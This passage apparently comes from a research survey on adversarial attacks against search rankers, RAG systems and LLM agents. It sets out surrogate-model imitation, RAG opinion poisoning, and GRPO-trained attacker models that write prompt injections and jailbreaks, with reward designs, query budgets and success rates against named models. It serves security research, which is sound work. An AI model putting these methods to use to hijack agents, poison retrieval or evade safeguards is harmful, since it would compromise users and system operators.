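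The copy is a BERT model, a small language model that here gives each passage a relevance score $r$ for the query. If the victim ranks passage $i$ above passage $j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\log\left(1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}\right).$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the copy scores the victim's preferred passage two points higher than the other passage, and about 2.13 if it scores that passage two points lower. Training therefore pushes the copy towards the victim's ranking.

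The closest copy of MiniLM shared 77.2% of its top ten passages with the victim on 43 test queries. That copy had first trained on a sample of MS MARCO, the dataset that MiniLM's developers had used. A real attacker may not know which dataset to use, so the attacks relied on a copy that had first trained on other public data. That copy shared 77.0%, and one with no earlier training in ranking shared 70.9%. For comparison, two models that the researchers trained the same way from different random seeds shared 75.3%.

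### Writing text to fool the copy

The attack on the copy, called PAT (pairwise anchor-based trigger), adds a six-word trigger to the front of a passage. The trigger is meant to make the passage rank above an anchor, which is the top three passages joined together.

PAT builds the trigger one word at a time. A language model suggests likely next words, and gradients from the copy shift these suggestions towards words that would help the passage beat the anchor. The search keeps the ten best partial triggers. It scores each possible next word $w$, added to the trigger so far $t$, by

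$$s(q,t\oplus w)+\lambda_1\log P(t\oplus w)+\lambda_2 f(p,t\oplus w).$$

The first term is the copy's relevance score for the query $q$. The second rewards fluent text, and the third rewards a trigger that seems to belong with the passage $p$. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ were 0.1 and 0.8.

For each of 100 queries, Liu and colleagues tried to promote the five lowest-ranked of about 1,000 passages. The table gives the share that rose at all and the share that reached the top 100.

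| Text added | BERT-Large: rose | BERT-Large: top 100 | MiniLM: rose | MiniLM: top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | 93.8% | 21.6% | 92.2% | 15.2% |
| PAT without the fluency and fit terms | 95.6% | 40.0% | 97.6% | 33.4% |
| The search query itself | 100% | 91.2% | 100% | 89.8% |

The paper's headline figures, nearly 98% promoted and nearly 40% in the top 100, match the results of the version without the two constraints. The full method, with both constraints, did about half as well.

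Imitation made PAT more effective on MiniLM. The attack moved 10.2% of passages into the top 50 when it used the copy, but only 2.4% when it used a similar model trained on public relevance labels.

Pasting the query into the passage worked far better than either version of PAT and needed no copy of the victim, but it was easy to spot. Human annotators judged 10% of those passages to be normal, compared with 70% of PAT's. At one setting, a spam detector flagged 80% of the passages with pasted queries and 14% of PAT's. At a stricter setting, it flagged 98% and 86% respectively, so PAT's advantage in avoiding detection depends on how many false alarms the search engine's operator will accept.

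### How many queries a good copy needs

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, measured the effect of limiting how many queries the attacker can label. They trained one copy of the victim, MiniLM, on its rankings for 6,837 queries and another on its rankings for 200 of those queries. A third surrogate was trained only on a public question-answering dataset, without any output from the victim.

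They used these surrogates in several attacks. Brittle-BERT adds up to 12 tokens, chosen with the surrogate's gradients and without regard to fluency. Their own method, IDEM, has a language model write up to 500 short sentences connecting the query to the document. The surrogate only helps choose which sentence to insert and where, based on a weighted sum of relevance and coherence.

The table shows the share of documents that reached the top ten from places 51 to 100.

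| Queries used to train the surrogate | Top-ten overlap with victim | Brittle-BERT | PAT | IDEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,837 | 73.1% | 81.3% | 30.6% | 87.4% |
| 200 | 41.0% | 33.2% | 8.5% | 74.8% |
| 0 | 27.3% | 43.4% | 2.7% | 65.3% |

Cutting the labelled queries from 6,837 to 200 reduced the success of Brittle-BERT and PAT by more than half, and that of IDEM by about a seventh. An ordinary language model writes IDEM's sentences, so errors in the surrogate can make IDEM choose a poor sentence but not a meaningless one.

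The gap was wider for the five lowest-ranked of about 1,000 documents. Brittle-BERT's success fell from 61.5% to 9.0%, and IDEM's from 54.3% to 39.6%.

With only three surrogates, the study can't show how many queries between 200 and 6,837 would be enough. A good copy may also be little help to an attacker who doesn't mind being conspicuous, because pasting the query at the front put 86.9% of the first group into the top ten, almost as many as IDEM with the best copy.

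### Attacks that use a generic ranking model

*EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attack. *Surrogate-aware* attacks train a surrogate on the victim's rankings. *Surrogate-agnostic* attacks use a generic ranking model already trained on public data. The generic model still stands in for the victim, but the attacker doesn't need to query the victim to train it and doesn't have to retrain it when the victim changes.

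EMPRA, the paper's own method, starts from a sentence in the target document. It converts the sentence into a vector, moves the vector a little towards text that suits the query, and turns the result back into words. After 25 rounds it has a new sentence that mixes the document's subject with the query's. A ranking model then helps choose the best sentence and where to insert it, as in IDEM.

EMPRA moved 95.6% of documents from places 51–100 into the top ten when it used the 6,837-query copy of MiniLM. The figure was 83.1% with the 200-query copy and ranged from 74.3% to 85.2% with four generic models, so the small copy was no better than a well-chosen public model. The paper's headline figure of almost 96% comes from the 6,837-query copy, although it presents EMPRA as an attack that doesn't rely on surrogates. This "surrogate-agnostic" attack may also require queries to the victim, because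 it can use the victim's top-ranked document as a guide.

Texts made with the copy of MiniLM also reached the top ten on two ranking models that the attacker had never queried, 92.2% of the time on one and 89.6% on the other. All three victims were trained on MS MARCO, so the copy may have learned more about what rankers trained on that dataset have in common than about what is specific to MiniLM. The *Order-Disorder* comparison is stronger evidence that imitation itself helps, because the surrogate that did worse there was also trained on MS MARCO.

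### Using the copy as a training environment

A hotel owner usually wants to rank well for many related searches, such as "cheap hotel near the station" and "city centre rooms". In *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for one edit that would promote a document for a group of queries.

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. A small neural network chooses words to add to the document or to replace with synonyms. It tries each edit on a copy trained on the victim's rankings, rather than on the victim itself. The copy also returns scores, which the victim does not, and the method bases the reward on them.

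Let $\Delta_q$ be the document's score for query $q$ minus the score of an anchor document ranked somewhat higher. The reward for an edit is

$$R=\begin{cases}-\xi & \text{if } \min_q \Delta_q<0,\\ \max_q \Delta_q+N & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\xi$ is a fixed penalty and $N$ rewards natural text. The program therefore earns nothing for an edit that beats the anchor on 19 queries and loses on the twentieth.

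Real search engines change as their collections change, so the researchers updated the victim in four stages. After each stage, they trained the copy for one more pass on new rankings from the victim, which takes less computation than training a new copy from scratch. The table shows the results of adding five words to documents that ranked between 95th and 100th on average, for 200 groups of 20 queries.

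| Change to the victim | Rose for every query in the group | Average rise | Reached the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.7 places | 6.5% |
| Operator adds documents | 37.7% | 34.2 places | 3.2% |
| Operator removes documents | 66.2% | 55.3 places | 15.8% |
| Operator trains the victim to rank promoted documents low | 19.8% | 17.4 places | 0.8% |

Removing documents helped the attacker, probably because it left fewer competitors. Training against documents that had suddenly risen was the only change that nearly eliminated the attacker's top-ten results. There is no comparison with an attacker who kept using the old copy, so it is unclear how much updating the copy helped.

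With an unchanged victim, using the victim itself in place of the copy raised the first figure only from 48.6% to 49.8%, so the copy's errors weakened the attack very little. However, Liu and colleagues trained and tested the attack on the same groups of queries, so the results don't show how well it would work on new ones.

### Copying the retriever in a RAG system

A RAG system is harder to copy because it normally returns an answer instead of a ranked list. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) recovered the retriever's choices by asking the system to repeat the retrieved text word for word. This worked on ChatGPT with web search in March 2025, and they used the same method on RAG systems they had built from open models.

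They labeled the repeated passages as preferred and used lower-ranked or random passages as the rejected ones. They then fine-tuned a public ranking model on these labels, using a loss like the one in *Order-Disorder* but with several rejected passages at once. Next, they used PAT to write triggers for existing documents that supported one side of a controversial question. They aimed to fill the three places in the language model's context with these documents so that its answer would lean the same way.

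The table shows how often the attack shifted Llama-3-8B's answers on 30 topics. "For" and "against" are the opinions the attacker wanted.

| Retriever | For: public model | For: copy | Against: public model | Against: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 43.3% | 53.3% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| Co-Condenser | 23.3% | 43.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| ANCE | 43.3% | 53.3% | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 23.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 40.0% |

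Imitation helped in all eight comparisons, by two to six topics out of 30. Asking the same question twice without an attack changed the answer's opinion on about two topics, so the smallest gains could be chance, but a gain in every comparison suggests the effect is real.

The number of calls the attack needs is uncertain. The attacker could make unlimited calls, and the training questions came from a collection of about 500 queries and 500,000 documents.

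PoisonedRAG, which simply puts the question in the planted text, did about as well as FlippedRAG without using a copy. With Contriever as the retriever, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 56.7% of topics in one direction and 66.7% in the other. FlippedRAG succeeded on 53.3% in the "against" direction, and the paper gives both 53.3% and 63.3% for the other. As with search engines, the advantage of using a copy was that the planted documents were harder to detect. At one setting, a spam detector flagged 98.0% of PoisonedRAG's documents, 24.8% of FlippedRAG's and 7.2% of unmodified ones.

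An attacker who can see only a short list of results can still make a good copy. In *SentAttack*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed a system that returns ten documents per query. They fed each of the ten back in as a new query, so 11 calls returned up to 110 results, including some duplicates. To train the copy, they used the original ten as preferred documents and the later results as rejected ones that were still close to the subject.

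SentAttack uses this copy to find typical documents on the subject, joins one to the document the attacker wants to promote, and then replaces words with synonyms. It got 35.2% of target documents into the top ten, compared with 38.8% when it used the real retriever's gradients. But only 8.2% of the attacked documents were in the top ten after a separate ranking model, which the attacker had not copied, reordered 100 candidates.

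Other researchers have applied imitation to recommender systems. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) gives more weight to the top places in a list because people notice them more. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) covers recommenders built on language models with hidden prompts. The attacker infers a likely prompt while training the copy, then promotes an item by editing its description and inventing user histories.

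To attack language models that rank search results, *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) uses gradients from open models, which is simpler than fine-tuning a copy of the victim. Its short, readable adversarial texts also transferred between models.

### Why a close copy can transfer poorly

Researchers usually judge a copy by how well it agrees with the victim on ordinary text, but this agreement poorly predicts whether text designed to fool one will also fool the other. In *Order-Disorder*, PAT's triggers moved 25.8% of passages into the top 100 on the copy of MiniLM but only 15.2% on MiniLM itself. The copy of BERT-Large matched its victim less closely than the MiniLM copy did, sharing 71.3% of the victim's top ten, yet triggers made on it worked almost as often on the victim (21.6%) as on the copy (22.0%).

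The attack's success also depends on the victim's robustness. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the copy of ANCE had the lowest overlap of the four, at 56.7%, but its triggers raised documents on ANCE by 86 to 89 places on average. The copy of Qwen3-Embedding-4B had an overlap of 60.2%, but its triggers raised documents by only 35 to 40 places on the real model.

Different measures of agreement can also rank the same models differently. The 200-query copy of MiniLM shared more of the victim's top ten than the public model did, but Brittle-BERT worked less well with the copy. By another measure, which gives most weight to the first few places, the public model was closer to the victim, at 37.6% against 31.2%. Fine-tuning on so few queries may also have given the copy quirks of its own. An attack guided by the copy's gradients would exploit those quirks, which would not work on the victim.

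A copy of a chatbot can miss behaviour that its training examples don't show. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a surrogate trained only to reproduce a medical model's answers. The surrogate can match the original on medical questions and still give unsafe replies where the original would refuse. Such a copy would probably be a poor surrogate for developing jailbreaks, for the same reason as a base model without safety training. The attacker could add harmful requests and the victim's refusals to the training data, but the provider could notice those queries much more easily.

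## Fine-tuning an attacker model on the victim's responses

PAIR and TAP use an attacker model to write jailbreaks without updating its weights. During a search, its prompt includes its earlier attempts, but the next search starts without them. An attacker can instead use the victim's responses to fine-tune the attacker model, so that what worked on one target carries over to the next.

This is reinforcement learning, and the attacker model is the *policy*. The policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid z)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes the text $y$ when given the task $z$. The task includes the attacker's goal and, in most of the studies below, the user's request and the place where the text will appear. The *reward* $r(z,y)$ rates the outcome, in the simplest case as 1 if the victim carried out the attacker's goal and 0 if it didn't. Training changes the weights to raise the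 average reward:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid z)}\big[r(z,y)\big].$$

One round of training has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several texts for the same task.
2. The program tries each text on the victim in a separate run, for example inside an e-mail that an agent will read.
3. A checker turns each response into a reward. For an agent, this can be a program that looks for the injected action. For a written answer, it is usually another language model.
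4. The program adjusts the attacker model's weights to make the texts with high rewards more likely.

The last step needs gradients only from the attacker model, which the attacker owns. The victim model stays fixed throughout. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) contrasts this setup with methods that train an attacker and a defender together.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of these attacks use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first used to train models on mathematics. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids this by comparing texts written for the same task. If the attacker model writes $K$ texts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the *advantage* of text $i$ is

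$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},\qquad \bar r=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}r_j,\qquad \sigma_r=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}(r_j-\bar r)^2}.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training makes texts with positive advantages more likely and texts with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125\times0.875}\approx0.331$. The successful text has an advantage of $0.875/0.331\approx2.65$, and each failed text has an advantage of $-0.125/0.331\approx-0.38$. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker model learns nothing from the group.

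To keep any one update from changing the model too much, GRPO maximises

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon_c,1+\epsilon_c)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the text's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. With $\epsilon_c=0.2$, raising a successful text's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further gain. The last term penalises the attacker model for moving away from the original model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

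A group is useful only if it contains at least one success and one failure. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call such a group informative. If each attempt has an independent chance $s$ of working, the probability of an informative group is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

The chance that a group of eight attempts includes at least one success is 57% when one attempt in ten succeeds, 7.7% when one in a hundred does, and 0.8% when one in a thousand does. Nearly all the queries can therefore go to waste against a well-defended victim.

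### Rewards that are not all or nothing

Rare success is less of a problem for training an attacker when the reward scores some failures higher than others. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train an attacker that makes models write extremely long replies, which run up the operator's costs. The reward rises with the length of the reply, so a 3,000-token reply earns more than a 2,000-token one even if neither is long enough to do harm. On Phi-3, a small open model, the replies averaged 2.70 times the model's context window (the amount of text it is built to handle at once), while an evolutionary search reached 1.39 times.

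A victim that returns scores also allows graded rewards. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, the reward is the drop in the victim's confidence in the correct label $y$ when the attacker changes the text $x$ to $x'$:

$$r=C(y\mid x)-C(y\mid x').$$

An edit that lowers the victim's confidence in the correct answer from 92% to 70% gets a reward of 0.22, even though the victim still answers correctly. RL-ATTACK uses a simpler policy gradient method than GRPO. It multiplies each update by the reward itself instead of comparing the rewards of a group of texts.

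The attacker model is BERT, which suggests words to fill gaps in a sentence. Training changes about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. The attack removes each word in turn to find the three that most affect the victim's confidence, then tries up to 40 replacements for each.

The victims in the main test were BERT classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows their accuracy after the attack and the average number of queries per sentence, with and without training the attacker model.

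| Test set | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.73%, 18 queries | 2.03%, 13 queries |
| MNLI, matched | 3.00%, 14 queries | 0.90%, 15 queries |
| MNLI, mismatched | 2.10%, 32 queries | 0.80%, 16 queries |

The untrained attacker brought accuracy below 6%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the search. Training cut the remaining correct answers by more than half, and accuracy fell to about 2% or less within 20 queries. The query counts don't include training. Automatically measured similarity between the original and edited texts was only 0.65 to 0.73, so some edits may have changed the correct answer.

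For jailbreaks, RL-ATTACK trained the attacker on Llama Guard 4, an open safety classifier, and sent no training queries to the victims. It then tested the attacker on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.4-mini, using two judges for each. The victims gave fewer safe replies to the trained attacker than to the untrained one in all six comparisons, but the gap was only 0.4 to 5.1 percentage points in five of them. The standard errors were 2.6 to 4.9 points, so any one of these five gains could easily be chance. In the sixth comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo's safe replies fell from 61.5% to 42.0%, as judged by OpenAI's moderation service.

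### Training on an easier victim at the same time

An attacker usually learns only whether a prompt injection against an agent succeeded or failed, so training needs another way to get started. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which tries every text on both the well-defended model that the attacker wants to beat and an easier victim, Llama-3.1-8B.

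An attacker trained with ordinary GRPO succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B but almost never against well-defended models. Training on Llama first didn't solve this, because the finished attacker had become too specialised. Partway through that training, though, the attacker sometimes wrote texts that also worked on a stronger victim. Training on both models at once lets the attacker build on those texts before it loses the ability to write them.

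The reward for a text is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it works on both victims,}\\ \alpha & \text{if it works only on the well-defended one,}\\ 1-\alpha & \text{if it works only on the easier one,}\\ 0 & \text{if it works on neither.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the reward is the fraction of victims that the text works on. Suppose that, out of eight texts, one works on both victims, two work only on the less well-defended one and five fail. Their advantages are 2.12, 0.71 and −0.71 respectively. If no text had worked on the well-defended victim, the two that worked only on the other victim would still have had positive advantages.

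Wen and colleagues also removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, since the attacker model doesn't need to stay good at anything else. They rewarded the attacker model only if it marked where its text began and ended, which prevented endless outputs.

The attacker model was itself a copy of Llama-3.1-8B. It trained on 310 goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests a single tool-calling decision. It wrote eight texts per goal in each of 40 passes, for a total of 99,200 texts, each tried on both victims. The table compares the success of attackers trained on the listed victim with that of the better of two hand-written injections, on 100 new goals.

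| Victim | Hand-written injection | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 77% |

The paper's text reports a success rate of at least 80% on every victim model, but its results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are below 80%. For GPT-5, the researchers also trained the attacker against GPT-5-mini.

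The attacker models often settled on one way of writing, such as putting the same sentences before and after every goal. A person could then copy those sentences and stop using the model. When Wen and colleagues added rewards for variety, the model often raised its score with superficial changes, such as different capitalization, instead of finding new strategies.

### Comparing texts that all failed

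AutoInject, by Chen and colleagues, gets a reward from failed attempts by using another model to judge which of two texts is more promising. The attacker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which is appended to a fixed, hand-written injection. A feedback model, usually GPT-4o-mini, compares each new suffix $x$ with the best one so far, $x^*$, and its token probabilities are used to estimate $P(x\succ x^*)$, the chance that the new suffix is better. Unlike the comparison attack in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, AutoInject never uses the victim as the judge.

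The full reward is

$$R=0.7\,r^{\text{success}}+0.3\,r^{\text{user task}}+\gamma\,P(x\succ x^*),$$

where the first two terms record whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal and whether it finished the user's task. An attacker who can't observe the user's task can leave out the second term. The weight $\gamma$ starts at 0.8 and falls in steps to 0.1 halfway through the query budget, so that real outcomes come to matter more than the feedback model's opinion.

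When every attempt in a group fails at both tasks, two suffixes with comparison scores of 0.9 and 0.3 still get different rewards, 0.72 and 0.24 at the start. GRPO then rescales the differences within the group, so lowering $\gamma$ has almost no effect when every attempt has the same outcome. The attacker model keeps learning from GPT-4o-mini's guesses until an attempt succeeds. If those guesses are wrong about the victim, training can favor less effective suffixes.

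AutoInject trains separately for each pair of user task and attack goal, using groups of eight texts, and stops early if one suffix achieves both the attacker's goal and the user's task. The table gives results on all 949 AgentDojo pairs, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers tested only on the 144 banking pairs. The template column shows the best of six hand-written injections.

| Victim | Best template | AutoInject | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed, AutoInject |
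|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.60% | 58.00% | 48.45% | 41.77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.01% | 39.62% | 47.42% | 64.81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.87% | 50.37% | 73.20% | 64.28% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.48% | 47.97% | 39.18% | 60.38% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.60% | 11.49% | 80.41% | 90.20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.69% | 12.59% | 75.00% | 98.52% |

On four of the six victims, agents apparently completed more user tasks under attack than without one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward for finishing the user's task. Their scoring method probably contributes too, because it counts a pair as completed if any suffix achieved both goals, or if no suffix hijacked the agent and it finished the user's task in at least one attempt. This gave the agent many chances under attack, so the last column doesn't show that a typical attack makes an agent more useful.

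Repeated attempts also explain part of the attack's success. The next table shows AutoInject's results on the banking pairs with parts of the method removed.

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.69% | 36.57% |
| Without the feedback model | 95.14% | 25.00% |
| Without GRPO | 88.32% | 19.44% |
| Without either | 90.51% | 17.36% |

The version without GRPO never updates the attacker model's weights, though the model's prompt still includes the best suffix so far. Removing GRPO lowered the success rate on GPT-5-nano from 36.57% to 19.44%. On GPT-4.1-nano, an untrained model that made many attempts succeeded on about 90% of pairs. Training helps most against victims that are hard to attack but on which attacks occasionally succeed.

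The wording of the attacker model's prompt matters too. Some of the learned suffixes were nonsense strings built around the same unusual religious word, and one of these worked on 70 of the 949 pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues suspect the pattern came from examples in the prompt, which another model had written.

### Giving rare successes more weight

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, changed GRPO itself and trained the attacker model only against the victim they wanted to attack. They identified two problems. The attacker model can stop exploring and write near-copies of the few texts that happen to work. Even if it keeps exploring, the rare successes can have too little effect on training because there are so many failures.

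To deal with the first problem, PISmith monitors the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices of the next token are. When entropy falls below 0.5, the training objective adds a bonus for variety, which is larger when the average reward is low. The bonus stops above 0.5 because too much variety would turn the texts into gibberish. Like RL-Hammer, PISmith doesn't penalize the policy for moving away from the original model.

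For the second problem, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each successful text by

$$\gamma(\bar r)=\begin{cases}1+4\,\dfrac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5} & \text{if } \bar r<0.5,\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the group with one success out of eight, $\bar r$ is 0.125 and the multiplier is 4, so the success has an advantage of about 10.6 instead of 2.65, while each failure stays at −0.38. The seven failures add up to −2.65, which cancels the success's advantage in ordinary GRPO, but with PISmith the success outweighs them. The multiplier can't help a group with no successes, because there is no successful text to apply it to.

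The main test used Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections, as the victim. The attacker model, Qwen3-4B, trained on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset. It wrote 15 texts per example in each of ten passes, which took 15,000 queries. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each of the victim's replies followed the injected instruction. The table shows average success on 13 benchmarks, 12 of which the attacker model had not trained on.

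| Training method | One attempt | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith without the variety bonus | 9% | not reported |
| PISmith without the extra weight | 57% | not reported |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

Both changes helped, but keeping the attacker's texts varied helped more. The attacker model's prompt already suggested a strategy, which made the task easier than finding one from scratch. Every trained attacker had the same prompt, though, so the prompt can't explain the gap between ordinary GRPO and PISmith.

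PISmith also worked against agents. On InjecAgent, it succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 95% of single attempts, compared with 86% for RL-Hammer and 11% for ordinary GRPO. AgentDojo was harder because the agent has to complete a longer task and fill in the right details. After training on the office tasks, PISmith succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 24% of single attempts across the full benchmark, and at least one of ten attempts worked in 38% of cases.

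### Moving through progressively harder victims

All these changes to the training still require some of the attacker's attempts to earn a reward. Yin, Jin and colleagues found that both PISmith and RL-Hammer scored zero when trained against two models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Luna and the more robust Terra. To address this, they used a curriculum that trains one attacker model against a series of increasingly robust victims.

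The curriculum uses PISmith and the same attack tasks at every stage. Before each stage, the researchers freeze the attacker model and test it on the possible next victims. They choose the most robust victim that the attacker beats at least occasionally. If it beats none of them, they need an easier intermediate victim.

The test used AgentDyn, which has 560 attack cases in software development, daily life and shopping. The attacker model, again Qwen3-4B, trained only on the software cases, and the only feedback it received was whether each attack worked. Each cell in the table gives the success rate for a single attempt, followed by the rate of at least one success in ten attempts.

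| Training victims, in order | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The tested victim only | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and the tested victim together (RL-Hammer) | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 0.4% / 1.4% | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 66.3% / 87.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | not tested | 0.9% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 69.6% / 93.8% | 18.3% / 45.0% |

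Results depend on which weak model the attacker trains against first. The attacker learned from GPT-4o-mini's responses to write forceful orders cancelling the user's request, which the newer models ignored. Training against GPT-5-nano instead produced texts that presented the attacker's goal as an extra step in the user's task. These worked much better on Luna, and later stages made them shorter and less insistent.

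The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. After training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts on Terra, which was enough for training on Terra itself to raise the rate to 29.2% on the same software cases.

### Spreading the cost of training

Training an attacker model can take thousands of queries, so the cost per target depends on how often the attacker reuses it. If training takes $T$ queries, each target takes another $q$ and there are $N$ targets, the average cost per target is

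$$\frac{T}{N}+q.$$

In the main PISmith test, $T$ was 15,000, $q$ was 10 and $N$ was 1,700, for an average of about 19 queries per case. PAIR used 43.8 queries per case and TAP used 48.3, with no training. PISmith would use fewer total queries than PAIR after about 444 cases and fewer than TAP after about 392. For a single target, PISmith would need 15,010 queries, compared with about 44 for PAIR. But PAIR's average success rate in this test was only 16%, so an attacker might still find the training worthwhile.

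The table compares how the systems spread their queries.

| System | Attacker model | Feedback in training | Training queries | Use on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | Llama-3.1-8B | Success or failure on two victims | 99,200 to the main victim, plus as many to the easier one | Reuses the trained model |
| AutoInject | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Success or failure, optionally the user's task, and another model's comparisons | Up to 260 per pair | Trains again, or reuses a suffix |
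| PISmith | Qwen3-4B | Success or failure | 15,000 in the main test | Reuses the trained model |
| *Climbing the Hill* | Qwen3-4B | Success or failure | One PISmith run per victim in the curriculum | Reuses the trained model |
| RL-ATTACK, jailbreaks | BERT | A safety classifier's confidence | None to the final victim | Reuses the trained model |

AutoInject's total running time grows with each pair. Using the full budget for one pair takes about an hour and a half on a single older graphics card, most of it waiting for the victim to reply. AutoInject therefore suits an attacker with one valuable target, while PISmith suits one who wants to attack many.

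The curriculum takes more queries up front because it repeats training for each victim. At PISmith's default settings, the 180 software cases would take 27,000 queries per stage, or 81,000 for three stages. The test before each stage takes only 1,800 queries and can save the attacker from running a stage that is bound to fail.

Queries to an easier victim don't always count towards the attack's query budget. In the PISmith study, Yin and colleagues counted 30,000 training queries for RL-Hammer, twice as many as for PISmith. But about half of RL-Hammer's queries went to an open model that the attacker could run privately, so both methods send about the same number to the defended victim.

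A larger training budget can also change how the methods compare. When Ma and colleagues gave RL-Hammer and PISmith their published training schedules instead of a budget matched to AutoDojo's, both improved against nearly every defence, and PISmith improved substantially. PISmith's schedule consisted of ten passes over 280 pairs of user task and attack goal, with 16 attempts per pair in each pass, for a total of 44,800 attempts. AutoDojo still had the highest success rate against eight of the defences.

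Researchers who test defences often train a new attacker for every version of the victim, so that each defence faces an attack adapted to it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a GRPO attacker that uses about 19,200 queries for each model and defence. This budget is based on when training levelled off on undefended models, so training against a defended model might take longer.

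These totals leave out the risk of account bans. RL-ATTACK avoided GPT-5, Claude and Gemini Pro because a few harmful prompts could get an account suspended. *Climbing the Hill* nevertheless trained on GPT-5.6 models through public APIs. Injection tests may attract less attention than jailbreaks because the user's own request is harmless.

### New tasks and new victims

Reusing an attacker model saves queries only if it works on tasks and victims outside its training. PISmith's attacker generalised well across question-answering and summarising tasks, and its single-attempt success rate ranged from 61% to 97% on the 12 new benchmarks. It generalised less well between kinds of agent task. Adding software tasks from AgentDyn to its training raised its single-attempt success rate against GPT-5-nano in AgentDojo from 24% to 52%, which suggests that the original training set was too narrow.

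The overall AgentDyn results in *Climbing the Hill* include the software cases on which the attacker trained. Against Terra, at least one of ten attempts worked in 58.3% of those cases, compared with 45.0% of daily-life cases and 31.7% of shopping cases. On AgentDojo, which the attacker had never seen, the rate was 29.9%. The same attacker model had scored zero on AgentDojo before the curriculum, so some of the skill carried over.

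Transfer between victims varies more. The RL-Hammer attacker trained on GPT-4o succeeded on 56% of goals against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38% against Claude Sonnet 4, but only 1% against GPT-5 and none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker trained on GPT-5-mini never worked on GPT-5, even though the two models are closely related.

The attacker trained through Terra transferred more widely. The table gives its results on seven models that were not part of its training.

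| New victim | One attempt | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% |

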